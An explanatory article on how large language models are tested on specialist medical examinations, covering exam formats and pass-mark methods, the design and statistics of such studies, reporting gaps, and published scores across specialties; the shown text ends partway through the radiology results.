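# Large language models on specialist medical examinations: what the scores measure and what clinical use requires

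## What are specialist medical tests, and which models take them?

Specialist medical examinations are the tests doctors take to qualify in one branch of medicine, such as neurology, radiology or surgery. They come late in training, after the general test that licenses a doctor to practise, and many consist largely of multiple-choice questions about fictional patients. Since early 2023, researchers have put such questions to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. There are now hundreds of these studies, and their usual measure is accuracy, the share of questions on which a model's answer matches the examiners' key.

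### From licence to specialty

The route differs by country. In the United States, a doctor must pass the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) describes their timing. Students typically take Step 1, on basic science, after two years of medical school. They usually take Step 2 CK ("clinical knowledge") in the fourth year, after 18 months to two years of rotations through hospital departments. Step 3 comes after at least six months to a year of postgraduate work. The USMLE is a licensing examination, but *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?*, a comparison of two ChatGPT versions on Step 3 questions, notes that its scores are also associated with residency matching, the process that assigns graduates to specialist training.

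Other countries hold a separate entrance examination for specialist training. Spain has the MIR, and India has had the AIIMS and NEET-PG papers. The Indian papers supply much of MedMCQA, a large public question set used to compare models. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for LLMs, MedMCQA has about 194,000 questions in 21 subjects, taken from entrance papers from 1991 to 2022 and from mock tests that medical professionals wrote.

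Specialty certification comes last. British physicians sit a Specialty Certificate Examination, which neurology trainees normally take in the penultimate year of higher training, according to the Federation of Royal Colleges of Physicians' *Specialty Certificate Examination in Neurology*. Candidates answer 200 five-option multiple-choice questions in two three-hour papers. Correct answers earn one mark and wrong answers lose none, according to the Federation's *Specialty Certificate Examinations*. American specialty boards run their own certifying examinations, and residents also take in-training examinations that track their progress. Both kinds are common in LLM studies.

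Researchers like these tests because anyone who obtains an exam paper gets questions, an agreed answer key and a pass mark for human candidates, without having to recruit patients. The tests are also standardized, which *Evaluation of large language models in medical examinations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as having fixed procedures, materials and scoring rules, so that the assessment is as nearly as possible the same at different times and places.

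### What one question asks

The standard format is the single-best-answer question. The item-writing guide from the National Board of Medical Examiners, a sponsor of the USMLE, divides each such item into a vignette (a short description of a patient), a lead-in (the question itself) and a set of options (NBME, 2021). The following is an invented neurology item in this format.

> A 61-year-old man who has smoked for forty years comes to the clinic because his thighs have grown weaker over three months. He has trouble rising from a chair, and his mouth is constantly dry. Sensation is normal. His knee jerks are absent at first but return after he straightens his legs hard for ten seconds. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
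>
> (A) Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis; (B) Chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy; (C) Lambert–Eaton myasthenic syndrome; (D) Myasthenia gravis; (E) Polymyositis

The key is C. In Lambert–Eaton syndrome, the nerve releases too little of the chemical that makes the muscle contract. A burst of effort briefly corrects the shortage, so the reflexes return. The dry mouth fits the diagnosis, and the smoking suggests the lung cancer that often causes the disease. The other options are wrong but not absurd. Polymyositis also weakens the thighs, and myasthenia gravis affects the same junction between nerve and muscle, though it normally leaves the reflexes alone. This follows NBME's guidance that wrong options should be less correct than the key but need not be wholly wrong, provided that all the options can be ranked on one scale, here from least to most likely. NBME also recommends that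 writers cover the options and check that a well-prepared candidate could still name the answer.

So the item tests whether a candidate can recognise a pattern of findings and distinguish it from similar conditions. A different lead-in on the same vignette ("Which investigation should come next?") would test management. Some examinations also ask for a single fact without describing a patient. Even a good vignette leaves out much of the clinical work, because someone has already decided to ask this man about his mouth and to test his reflexes twice.

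### The pass mark

The USMLE and Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) both hold each candidate to a standard of proficiency rather than failing a fixed share of candidates. Examiners must turn that standard into a number of correct answers.

RCEM's *Setting the Pass Mark* (2026) explains the Angoff method, the most familiar way to set a pass mark. A panel of practising consultants reads every item and imagines a group of "minimally competent" candidates, who only just deserve to pass. Each judge estimates what proportion of that group would answer the item correctly. The judges discuss their differences and may revise their estimates. The college then averages the estimates for each item and adds up the averages. If the judges estimated on average that 55 percent of these candidates would spot Lambert–Eaton syndrome, the item above would add 0.55 to the total.

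In the college's worked example, the averages for 180 items sum to 107.12. For its later examinations, RCEM adds one standard error of measurement, which allows for the imprecision of any single score and is 5.72 here. The pass mark is therefore 113 out of 180, or 62.8 percent. Only 24 percent of candidates reach it, so a score of 63 percent on this paper would put a candidate in the top quarter, even though it might look mediocre as a school mark.

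Some examinations set the pass mark in other ways. The Specialty Certificate Examinations moved to statistical test equating in September 2020, according to the Federation of Royal Colleges of Physicians' *SCE pass mark review*. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* describes such methods as using candidates' performance on "anchor" items to compute the pass mark. For the USMLE, a management committee considers advice from outside panels of physicians and educators, surveys of training directors and others, and trends in performance. After doing so, it raised the Step 2 CK standard from 214 to 218 on the test's three-digit scale, as announced in USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025). USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts* states that passing requires roughly 60 percent of items correct, the threshold most early LLM studies used.

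The meaning of a model's pass depends on which candidates the judges had in mind when they set the pass mark. According to the Federation of Royal Colleges of Physicians' *MRCP(UK) Part 2 Written Examination* (2025), the panel that reviewed the standard for this British physicians' examination in November 2025 used trainees working in the National Health Service as its reference group. The borderline candidate the panel imagined is therefore a doctor who sees patients every day. The colleges also do not judge trainees on the written paper alone. MRCP(UK)'s *Specialty Certificate Examinations* describes the test as one part of a "package of assessment" that trainees must complete, and the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow's *MRCP(UK) Specialty Examinations* presents it as a complement to workplace-based assessments, in which senior colleagues judge the trainee at work.

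The pass mark therefore shows only whether a doctor whom supervisors have already observed with patients also knows enough. In human trainees, knowledge and bedside skill tend to grow together, so an exam score is also some evidence of bedside skill. We can't assume the same link holds for a language model trained only on text.

### Three kinds of system

The models that take these examinations fall into three groups. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are not limited to one subject. They learn mainly by predicting the next fragment of text in enormous collections of writing, and they learn medicine as part of that general training.

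Medical models usually begin as general ones. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers adapt them. Developers may continue the same prediction training on medical text, and they may then fine-tune the model on example questions and instructions paired with good answers, sometimes adjusting only a small part of it to save computing power. PMC-LLaMA and Me-LLaMA came from Meta's LLaMA models in this way, and MedGemma from Google's Gemma. Researchers disagree about whether the extra training still produces better scores than those of a strong general model.

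Clinical AI tools, such as OpenEvidence, are products for clinicians that combine an LLM with retrieval. The system searches medical literature for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. This is meant to tie the answer to sources and reduce hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that LLMs sometimes produce.

Retrieval also makes the examination open-book, whereas human candidates generally take it closed-book. Some researchers switch searching off for that reason. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026), for example, excluded retrieval, browsing and every other tool. General-purpose chatbots can now search the web as well, so readers can no longer tell from a model's name alone whether its test was open-book.

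### From ChatGPT to a nearly solved benchmark

The standard benchmark, MedQA, predates ChatGPT. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, using questions from real and mock medical board examinations that were freely available online. The English part, in the style of the USMLE, has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. The team deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four, so random guessing scores 25 percent. Their programs searched 18 medical textbooks and tried to extract the answer from the passages they found. Two medically qualified reviewers judged that the textbooks held enough evidence to answer 88 percent of a sample of the English questions, but the best program scored only 36.7 percent.

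OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Ten weeks later, two groups published its results on USMLE questions within a day of each other. Kung and colleagues took 376 official sample questions, removed those with images, and typed the remaining 350 into ChatGPT, each in a new session. Two physicians graded the answers independently. When the questions were worded as in the examination, accuracy was 55.8 percent on Step 1, 59.1 percent on Step 2 CK and 61.3 percent on Step 3. Kung and colleagues described this performance as "at or near the passing threshold", but the percentages exclude answers that the graders classed as indeterminate. If those answers are counted as wrong, as an examiner would count them, accuracy falls to 36.1 percent on Step 1, 56.9 percent on Step 2 CK and 55.7 percent on Step 3.

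In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) tested the December 15, 2022 version of ChatGPT on four sets of questions. It scored 64.4 percent on free official questions for Step 1 and 57.8 percent on those for Step 2, but 44 and 42 percent on questions for the same steps from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. Their conclusion that ChatGPT had reached the level of a third-year medical student rests on only one of the four sets. ChatGPT was still an advance on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that did no better than chance on the same questions.

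Similar studies soon followed, extending beyond licensing examinations and beyond English. In *Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT-4 on the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Assessment*, Lai, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested the newer GPT-4 version of ChatGPT three times on 191 British questions. Wang and colleagues list studies on neurosurgery boards, the British radiology fellowship, Korean emergency medicine, the Peruvian licensing test and Spain's MIR. Results varied. On the Japanese radiology board examination, GPT-4 scored 65 percent and the original ChatGPT scored 40.8 percent. On the American anaesthesiology examination, GPT-4 was the only one of three models to pass, scoring 78 percent on the basic part and 80 percent on the advanced part.

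Scores on MedQA have risen so far that little room for improvement remains. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compares results from its own September 2026 tests with earlier results and two human reference points, a passing score of 60 percent and an expert score of 87 percent.

| Date | System | Accuracy on MedQA (English) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Textbook search plus reading program | 36.7% | Jin and colleagues |
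| 2022 | Best model fine-tuned for the task | 50.3% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2022 | Codex (OpenAI) | 60.2% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning effort | 96.9% | Freyer and colleagues |

The last row means that GPT-6.1 Sol missed 40 of 1,273 questions. When scores are this high, a benchmark can no longer separate the leading models, and specialists call it saturated. However, Nananukul and Kejriwal apply the term only to MedQA. On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, their best models reached 83.8 percent, compared with 90 percent for human experts.

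Many published scores are very different from those at the bottom of that table. Reviews often report figures near 70 percent. *Generative artificial intelligence in medical education* (Xie, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) cites a pooled accuracy of 72 percent over 36 studies of licensing examinations, and a score of 92.8 percent for GPT-5 on an American in-training examination in radiation oncology. The three work at a cancer hospital, two of them in radiation oncology and emergency medicine, and they write that strong examination performance "should not be equated with clinical readiness". The gap between the two scores and the doctors' caution about the higher one need separate explanations.

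## How is a study of this kind built and scored?

A study of this kind needs a set of questions with an answer key, access to a model, and a rule for scoring the replies. A small team can run one in a day. Cho and Sekaran (2026), in *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance*, put 83 British neurology questions to three chatbots and collected all 249 replies on April 17, 2026. Such a study involves a series of choices, many of which can change the score by several points even when the model stays the same.

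### Choosing the questions

Cho and Sekaran used 83 official sample questions, with permission from their publisher, MRCP(UK). Official questions are often public, so a model may have been trained on them (contamination), which would raise its score. The sample may also be easier or harder than the full paper of 200 questions that candidates face.

Commercial question banks can be much harder than official papers. In the study by Gilson and colleagues, ChatGPT scored about 20 points lower on Step 1 questions from a commercial bank than on official ones.

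The third option is to write new questions. In *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination* (Koç, Ataş and colleagues, 2026), two sleep specialists wrote 197 five-option questions that followed the content outline of the American certification examination. They chose the correct answers independently and agreed almost perfectly. A model can't have memorised questions that didn't exist when it was trained, so writing new ones removes one source of inflated scores. But no human candidates had answered these questions. The study used the real examination's pass mark of 80 percent, and nobody knows whether that mark is equally hard to reach on the new questions.

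Researchers then decide what to do with questions that refer to a picture. Keeping them in a text-only test tends to lower the model's score, because it has to answer without the evidence. Dropping them usually raises the score but narrows the examination. The effect can be small. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 of the 1,273 MedQA items as possibly lacking visual material, and leaving them out changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.08 points. The effect should be larger in radiology or dermatology, where reading images is much of the job. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing questions, takes the more informative approach of running 2,579 image items both with and without the picture. Without it, some GPT-5 models occasionally returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing. The benchmark counts these responses as errors, although one would want a colleague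 to point out a missing figure.

### Fixing the model

"GPT-4" refers to a family of models that changed over time, so a careful study records the dated version and the day of testing. It also records whether researchers typed questions into the public chat page or sent them by program through an API (application programming interface), because the two methods do not give the same results.

For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface between March and May 2026. They switched off memory and, where they could, web search. Across nine general benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the API. For GPT 5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference they measured between successive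 GPT versions. The companies do not disclose whether the API and the chat interface use exactly the same model, so a difference in models may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, an API score probably overstates the accuracy a doctor would get from the chat interface.

Temperature, the best-known setting, controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each next word. Wang, Baumann and colleagues varied it, along with a related setting, and found no significant change in accuracy. Results are less consistent for reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model generates to work through a question before answering. In *Medmarks*, raising it improved the scores of OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models on nearly every medical test. Freyer and colleagues compared low and high effort in three newer models on MedQA and found changes of +1.34, +1.02 and −0.94 points, none of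 them distinguishable from chance.

### Wording the prompt

Cho and Sekaran asked each chatbot to choose the single best answer and explain it in no more than 200 words. Koç and colleagues asked only for the best answer. Models, small ones in particular, can react to differences in wording that a human candidate would ignore. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) gives the example of one MedQA question put to Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini in five wordings. The model answered correctly under three of them and wrongly under two, one of which told it to play a physician taking a licensing examination.

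In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) measured the effect by giving the smaller version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, the same 4,183 MedMCQA questions in several ways.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 47.6% |
| Minimal prompt asking for the answer only | 43.0% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 41.9% |
| Three solved examples before the question | 35.7% |
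| No written reply: the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability | 51.8% |

The scores span 16 points, with the same model and questions throughout. Step-by-step reasoning and solved examples, which people recommend for better answers, made this model worse. Some of the loss may come from Sadanandan and Behzadan's limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) per reply, which could cut off long reasoning before the answer. MedGemma is also small by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest models.

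The order of the options also affects scores. When Sadanandan and Behzadan shuffled them, MedGemma changed its answer on 59.1 percent of questions, and the worst reordering lowered its accuracy by 27.4 points. Larger models are less sensitive to order, but it still affects them. *Medmarks* found that Grok 4's score on one small test varied by 11 points when the options were reordered, compared with 2 points when the test was rerun in the same order. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 5 and 3. Adding a fifth option to a four-option test also tends to lower scores, and by more than the lower chance of a lucky guess would explain if the models were sure of their answers.

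Each question should go into a new conversation, as it did in the neurology and sleep medicine studies. Otherwise the earlier questions and replies stay in the model's context and can make the next answer better or worse.

### From reply to mark

Unlike a human candidate, who fills in a box, a model answers in text, and a person or a program must find the chosen option in it. A simple matching rule may miss a correct answer because the model wrote "coronary sinus" instead of "B". *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on a broad general-knowledge test, one such rule found no answer in 94.1 percent of the replies from a very small EuroLLM model and in 0.1 percent of those from the largest Gemma 3 model. If a study counts unreadable replies as wrong, the first model's score mainly measures how well it follows the format. *Medmarks* reports the same problem, mostly with small and medically trained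 models, though even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a brief answer. Its developers rewrote their program to accept the letter, the text of the option, or both.

Some replies contain no answer, because the model refuses, runs out of space or hits a technical fault. *JMed48k* scores them all as wrong. Leaving them out raises the score, as it did by almost 20 points for Kung and colleagues' Step 1 figure. Freyer and colleagues repeated failed requests up to ten times and counted any that still failed as wrong. They did not repeat requests that had produced a valid but wrong answer. The retries raised the accuracy of one model, GLM-5, from 89.7 to 95.0 percent. The higher figure is better for judging what the model knows, though someone who has to rely on the service at work may prefer the lower one.

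### Three runs of the same paper

Because a model's replies vary by chance, many researchers ask each question several times and then need a rule for scoring mixed results. Under the strictest rule, a model gets credit for a question only when every run is right. Koç and colleagues used this rule for their 197 questions. They tested nine model configurations three times each between September 19 and 30, 2025, which produced 5,319 replies.

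Counting a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all three runs looks severe. Suppose a model answers 89 percent of questions correctly in any one run and its errors are independent across runs, so that each attempt at a question has an 89 percent chance of success. The chance of three correct answers is 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.70, so the model would score about 70 percent instead of 89.

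In practice, a model's errors are correlated across runs, because the same missing or wrongly learned facts affect every run. In the extreme case, the model would always answer the same 89 percent of questions correctly and miss the same 11 percent, and the strict rule would not lower its score. The rule can lower the score only on questions where the model's answer changes between runs.

The sleep medicine results lie close to that extreme. Averaged over the nine configurations, accuracy was 91.1 percent if one correct run in three was enough, 87.4 percent if two were needed, and 86.9 percent if all three were. The counts imply an accuracy of about 88.5 percent for a single run, so requiring three correct runs lowered accuracy by roughly 1.5 points. It would have lowered it by 19 points if errors were independent between runs. In 95.8 percent of cases, a configuration answered a question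 correctly in all three runs or in none. The scoring rule did affect some models' results. GPT-3.5 lost 11.2 points between the most lenient and the strictest scoring and fell from fourth place to seventh, while DeepSeek V3 lost half a point.

The study's main results are labelled as following the strict rule but match the counts for two correct runs out of three. Llama 3, for example, is listed at 68.5 percent, but its strict score was 65.5 percent. The paper also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top scorer, was correct in all three runs on 95.9 percent of questions but gave three identical replies on only 94.2 percent, and these figures cannot both be true.

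Other studies also suggest that models repeat their errors. In *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, a study of Spain's 2024 MIR examination, both models scored 90 percent or more. If two runs each scored 90 percent and their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, for 82 percent agreement. GPT-4o gave the same answer on 97.7 percent of questions and o1 on 96.6 percent. Older models were less consistent than their total scores suggested. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 scored between 60 and 62 percent on all five attempts at a 335-question paper, but it changed between 21 and 33 percent of its answers from one attempt to the next.

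### How precise is the percentage?

Even a perfectly consistent model would score differently on another set of questions. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Researchers compute it by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions 95 percent of the time. For a share of correct answers *p* on *n* questions, Wilson's method gives

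> centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
>
> half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. Take a model that answers 58 of 83 questions correctly, or 70 percent. The centre is 69.0 and the half-width 9.7, so the interval runs from about 59 to 79 percent. A pass mark of 60 lies just inside that interval, so the result does not establish that the model passes. With 70 percent on all 1,273 MedQA questions, the interval is only about 2.5 points either side.

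The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), understates uncertainty on short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. The formula also fails for perfect scores. A model with 83 correct answers out of 83 would get an interval of zero width, whereas Wilson's method gives 95.6 to 100 percent. Koç and colleagues say they used Wilson's method, but their symmetrical interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 93.2 to 98.7 percent, matches the familiar formula. Wilson's method would give 92.2 to 97.9 percent.

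An interval of this kind accounts for chance in which questions were selected. It treats the prompt, the route and the scoring rule described above as fixed, so it doesn't include the variation that comes from choosing them differently.

Comparing two models that took the same exam requires another calculation, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. McNemar's test excludes every question that both models got right or both got wrong. On the rest, two equally good models should each be right about half the time, as if a coin toss decided each question. In the neurology study, ChatGPT was right on 13 questions that Claude got wrong, and Claude was right on one that ChatGPT got wrong. The probability that 14 coin tosses split at least that unevenly, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 14)/2¹⁴, or 0.0018, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. ChatGPT and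 Gemini were each right on two questions that the other got wrong, which gives no reason to prefer either.

Judging a lead therefore requires the numbers of wins and losses, as well as the difference between them. A lead of ten questions has a p-value of 0.002 if it comes from 10 wins and no losses, but 0.20 if it comes from 30 wins and 20 losses. Studies with many models must also allow for the number of comparisons. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce one or two "significant" differences on average. Koç and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.0014 for comparisons among all the models.

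### Allowing for guesses

A score on a multiple-choice paper includes some luck. If a candidate knows a share *K* of the answers and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest, the expected score is *K* + (1 − *K*)/*k*. Solving for *K* gives the usual correction:

> *K* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 70 percent on a four-option paper becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60 percent. This assumes that the candidate knew 60 answers in a hundred, guessed blindly at the other 40 and got 10 of those right. With five options, the same 70 percent becomes 62.5, so raw scores from four-option and five-option papers are not quite comparable. The correction is smaller for high scores, and 95 percent on four options becomes 93.3. It is only rough, because few candidates guess blindly, and a model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time. Corrected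 scores are also not comparable with ordinary pass marks, which examiners set for raw scores.

### Compared with whom?

The choice of human comparison group doesn't change a model's score, but it can reverse the conclusion about whether the model outperforms people. The simplest comparison is with the pass mark, and the published results of real candidates set a higher standard. In the study of the Spanish MIR, the two models beat both the average candidate and the top 10 percent. They lost to a panel of instructors who were asked to agree on answers and could consult textbooks and AI tools, though they reportedly used these little.

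Some researchers recruit their own human comparison group. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* compared its two models with interns on a Chinese examination for laboratory staff. Interns are easier to beat than qualified staff. Koç and colleagues had no human group, which is a serious gap for newly written questions because nothing else shows how hard the questions are.

### What the published papers leave out

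Readers can account for these choices only if the paper states them, and most papers do not. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked 246 radiology studies of examinations and other tasks, all published by the end of 2024.

| Detail | Share of studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% |
| Date of testing | 35.8% |
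| Full prompt | 41.1% |
| Number of attempts | 22.8% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% |
| Comparison with human readers | 19.1% |

Two reporting checklists for such research appeared in mid-2024. Suh and colleagues found no significant improvement on any of these points in the months that followed, and the share of studies with a full prompt fell from 51.6 to 30.3 percent. Journals had little time to react, but *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation*, a more recent review of 43 studies in another field, finds much the same. Of those studies, 33 name an exact model or version, which is progress, but only 12 give the full prompt, eight give the date, and five report repeating their questions.

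Studies that test language models on medical examinations often omit details needed to repeat the test. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 such studies in *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*. Six give no date of testing, five give no prompt, and most identify the model only by a name such as GPT-4. The reviewers still rated ten of the 14 as high quality on their own checklist, so a good rating does not guarantee that anyone could repeat the test. Newer papers have reporting problems too. Cho and Sekaran give the exact day of their test but identify one model only as Gemini "Pro, thinking mode". Koç and colleagues list API version names for models that they tested through web pages.

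Studies often omit statistics as well. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, of which 16 percent reported any statistics.

Even careful studies often run each model only once. Freyer and colleagues ran their generative models once, and Cho and Sekaran did so deliberately, because a human candidate also gets one attempt. This is reasonable when the exam is long and the model's answers are consistent, but risky when the test is short. In *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, DeepSeek took the same short quiz three times and scored 71.4, 85.7 and 76.2 percent (15, 18 and 16 correct answers out of 21). A study with only one run could have reported any of these scores.

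## What do models score on specialist examinations?

In recent studies that tested language models on eleven specialty tests, the best model in each study scored between 79 and 94 percent. Weaker or older models scored far lower on the same questions. Pass marks, where stated, ranged from 55.5 to 75 percent, so a score that passes comfortably in one specialty can fail in another.

### Two tests in neurology

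The highest of those scores comes from Britain's Specialty Certificate Examination in neurology. Cho and Sekaran tested models on 83 official sample questions in April 2026. ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini Pro each answered 78 correctly (94.0 percent), and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 66 (79.5 percent). The pass mark for the full 2025 paper was 55.5 percent. Even with so few questions, all three models are clearly above that mark, because the lower end of Claude's confidence interval is 69.6 percent.

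Claude's lower score may partly reflect its settings. Cho and Sekaran list ChatGPT and Gemini as running in "thinking mode" but mention no such mode for Claude. The top-scoring models made some mistakes that a trainee might make. One question describes a soldier with nightmares, anxiety and guilt two weeks after an explosion killed two people in the same car. ChatGPT chose post-traumatic stress disorder, but the answer key gives adjustment disorder. The American criteria require symptoms to last more than a month for a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder.

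The British questions are public, and no people answered them for comparison with the models. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (2026) instead used 107 new questions written by board-certified neurologists, which 16 neurology residents in Texas also answered under exam conditions. The residents averaged 64.9 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for ChatGPT-5, 81.3 percent for GPT-4o, 77.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 and 68.2 percent for GPT-4. Four older models scored lower than the residents, and the first version of Gemini scored lowest at 39.3 percent.

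The size of the lead depended on the topic. In neuromuscular disease, where the residents did worst, they averaged 50.4 percent and ChatGPT-5 scored 82.4. In infections of the nervous system the two were almost level, at 69.3 and 70.6 percent. Each topic has only eight to 25 questions, so a single answer moves a model's topic score by at least four points. The models also rated their confidence in every answer from one to five. Those ratings did not correlate significantly with correctness for any of the eight models, so a user could not have used them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

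ChatGPT scored ten points lower here than on the British paper. The version was older, and the questions were new and possibly harder. The two studies are not enough to separate these explanations.

### Anaesthesiology, internal medicine and emergency care

Wojtas, Pak and Górski (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, tested five models on the complete official papers from two sittings of Poland's national specialty examination in anaesthesiology and intensive care. The papers had 240 five-option questions in total, all in Polish, and testing ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 89.6 percent over the two papers, and the other four models scored between 81.3 and 83.3 percent. The study does not give a pass mark.

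It does report how many of the doctors who sat the examination answered each question correctly. The models averaged 87.4 percent on the 199 questions that at least half of the doctors got right, and 66.3 percent on the 41 that most got wrong. Questions that were harder for doctors tended to be harder for models too, but the link was only moderate, with a rank correlation of about 0.36, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models still outscored the doctors on the 41 harder questions, since fewer than half of the doctors answered each of those correctly.

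*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* reports that 153 physicians who took the Polish cardiology examination in spring 2025 averaged 72.5 percent on its 120 questions. ChatGPT-5 scored 79.2 percent, which was not significantly better than the physicians' average, and ChatGPT-4 scored 77.5 percent. *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* used 209 self-assessment questions for nephrologists renewing their board certification. The counts in its results work out to 87.6 percent for GPT-5, 83.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.9 percent for GPT-4o.

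The Turkish Medical Specialty Examination is an entrance test for specialist training. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Emergency Medicine Specialty Examination Questions* (2026) compared six models with 40 medical students and doctors on 50 emergency medicine questions from the 2018 to 2023 examinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 46.4 correct answers (92.8 percent) over five runs. Ten specialists with at least five years' experience averaged 43.5 (87.0 percent), and fifth-year students averaged 29.1 (58.2 percent).

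The lead over the specialists was not statistically significant, and the study's significance tests are doubtful because they seem to treat each model's five runs as five separate candidates. Their degrees of freedom imply 70 observations, which is the 40 people plus 30 model runs. The questions were also old enough to have appeared in the models' training data.

### Surgery

British urology trainees must pass Part A of the Fellowship of the Royal College of Surgeons examination to complete their training. In *Performance of large language models*, Kafagi, Atassi and Kafagi (2026) took 240 questions from a proprietary bank, matched them to the official syllabus and gave them to four models five times each. The average scores were 82.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 79.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 76.1 percent for GPT-5.2 and 70.4 percent for Grok 4.1. The indicative pass mark was 74 percent.

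Kafagi and colleagues conclude that Grok failed, because its whole confidence interval (69.6 to 71.2 percent) lies below the pass mark of 74 percent. But that interval comes from five runs on the same questions, so it measures only how much Grok's answers varied between runs. An interval that also allows for the choice of questions, calculated with Wilson's method, runs from about 64 to 76 percent. By this method, only Gemini's interval (77 to 87 percent) lies wholly above the pass mark. The test has too few questions to show whether the other three models would pass.

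The models had to reply with a single letter and took less than a second per question on average. That probably left little or no room for reasoning, so the same models might do better in a slower mode. Their scores also varied sharply by topic. Claude answered every bladder cancer question correctly in every run, while Gemini, which scored highest overall, scored 62 percent on that topic. In paediatric urology no model exceeded 54.7 percent. The 240 questions cover 18 topics, an average of about 13 each, so topic scores are imprecise, but low scores from four models on the same topic are stronger evidence of a weakness than a low score from one.

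Candidates for the European hand surgery diploma judge 300 statements as true or false. They gain a point for each correct answer, lose one for each error and score nothing for a blank. In *Performance of large language models*, Güler, Muir and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the complete examination in October and November 2025 and marked the answers against the official key. Accuracy ranged from 72 percent for ERNIE 4.5 Turbo to 85 percent for GPT-5 Pro. Seven models reached 75 percent, which corresponds to 150 points, the practical target in guidance for candidates.

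Those percentages overstate performance because random guessing would get half of the statements right. The point system corrects for this. GPT-5 Pro got 85 percent of the statements right and scored 211 points, or 70 percent of the maximum, while ERNIE got 72 percent right and scored 131 points, or 44 percent.

In orthopaedics, *Performance of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Orthopaedic In-Training Examination* (2026) tested the models on 412 questions in the style of the American in-training examination. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.1 percent and GPT-5 scored 76.0 percent, according to the review *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery*. Published averages for fifth-year residents are 74.2 to 75.3 percent, so GPT-5 scored about the same as doctors near the end of their training.

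### Radiology and radiation oncology

Nearly every question on Japan's diagnostic radiology board examination includes images, and candidates need at least five years of training to take it. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, tested three models within two weeks of their release in November 2025. The questions are not publicly available online. The official answers are not available either, so radiologists agreed on an answer key for the 327 questions tested. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 74.6 percent.

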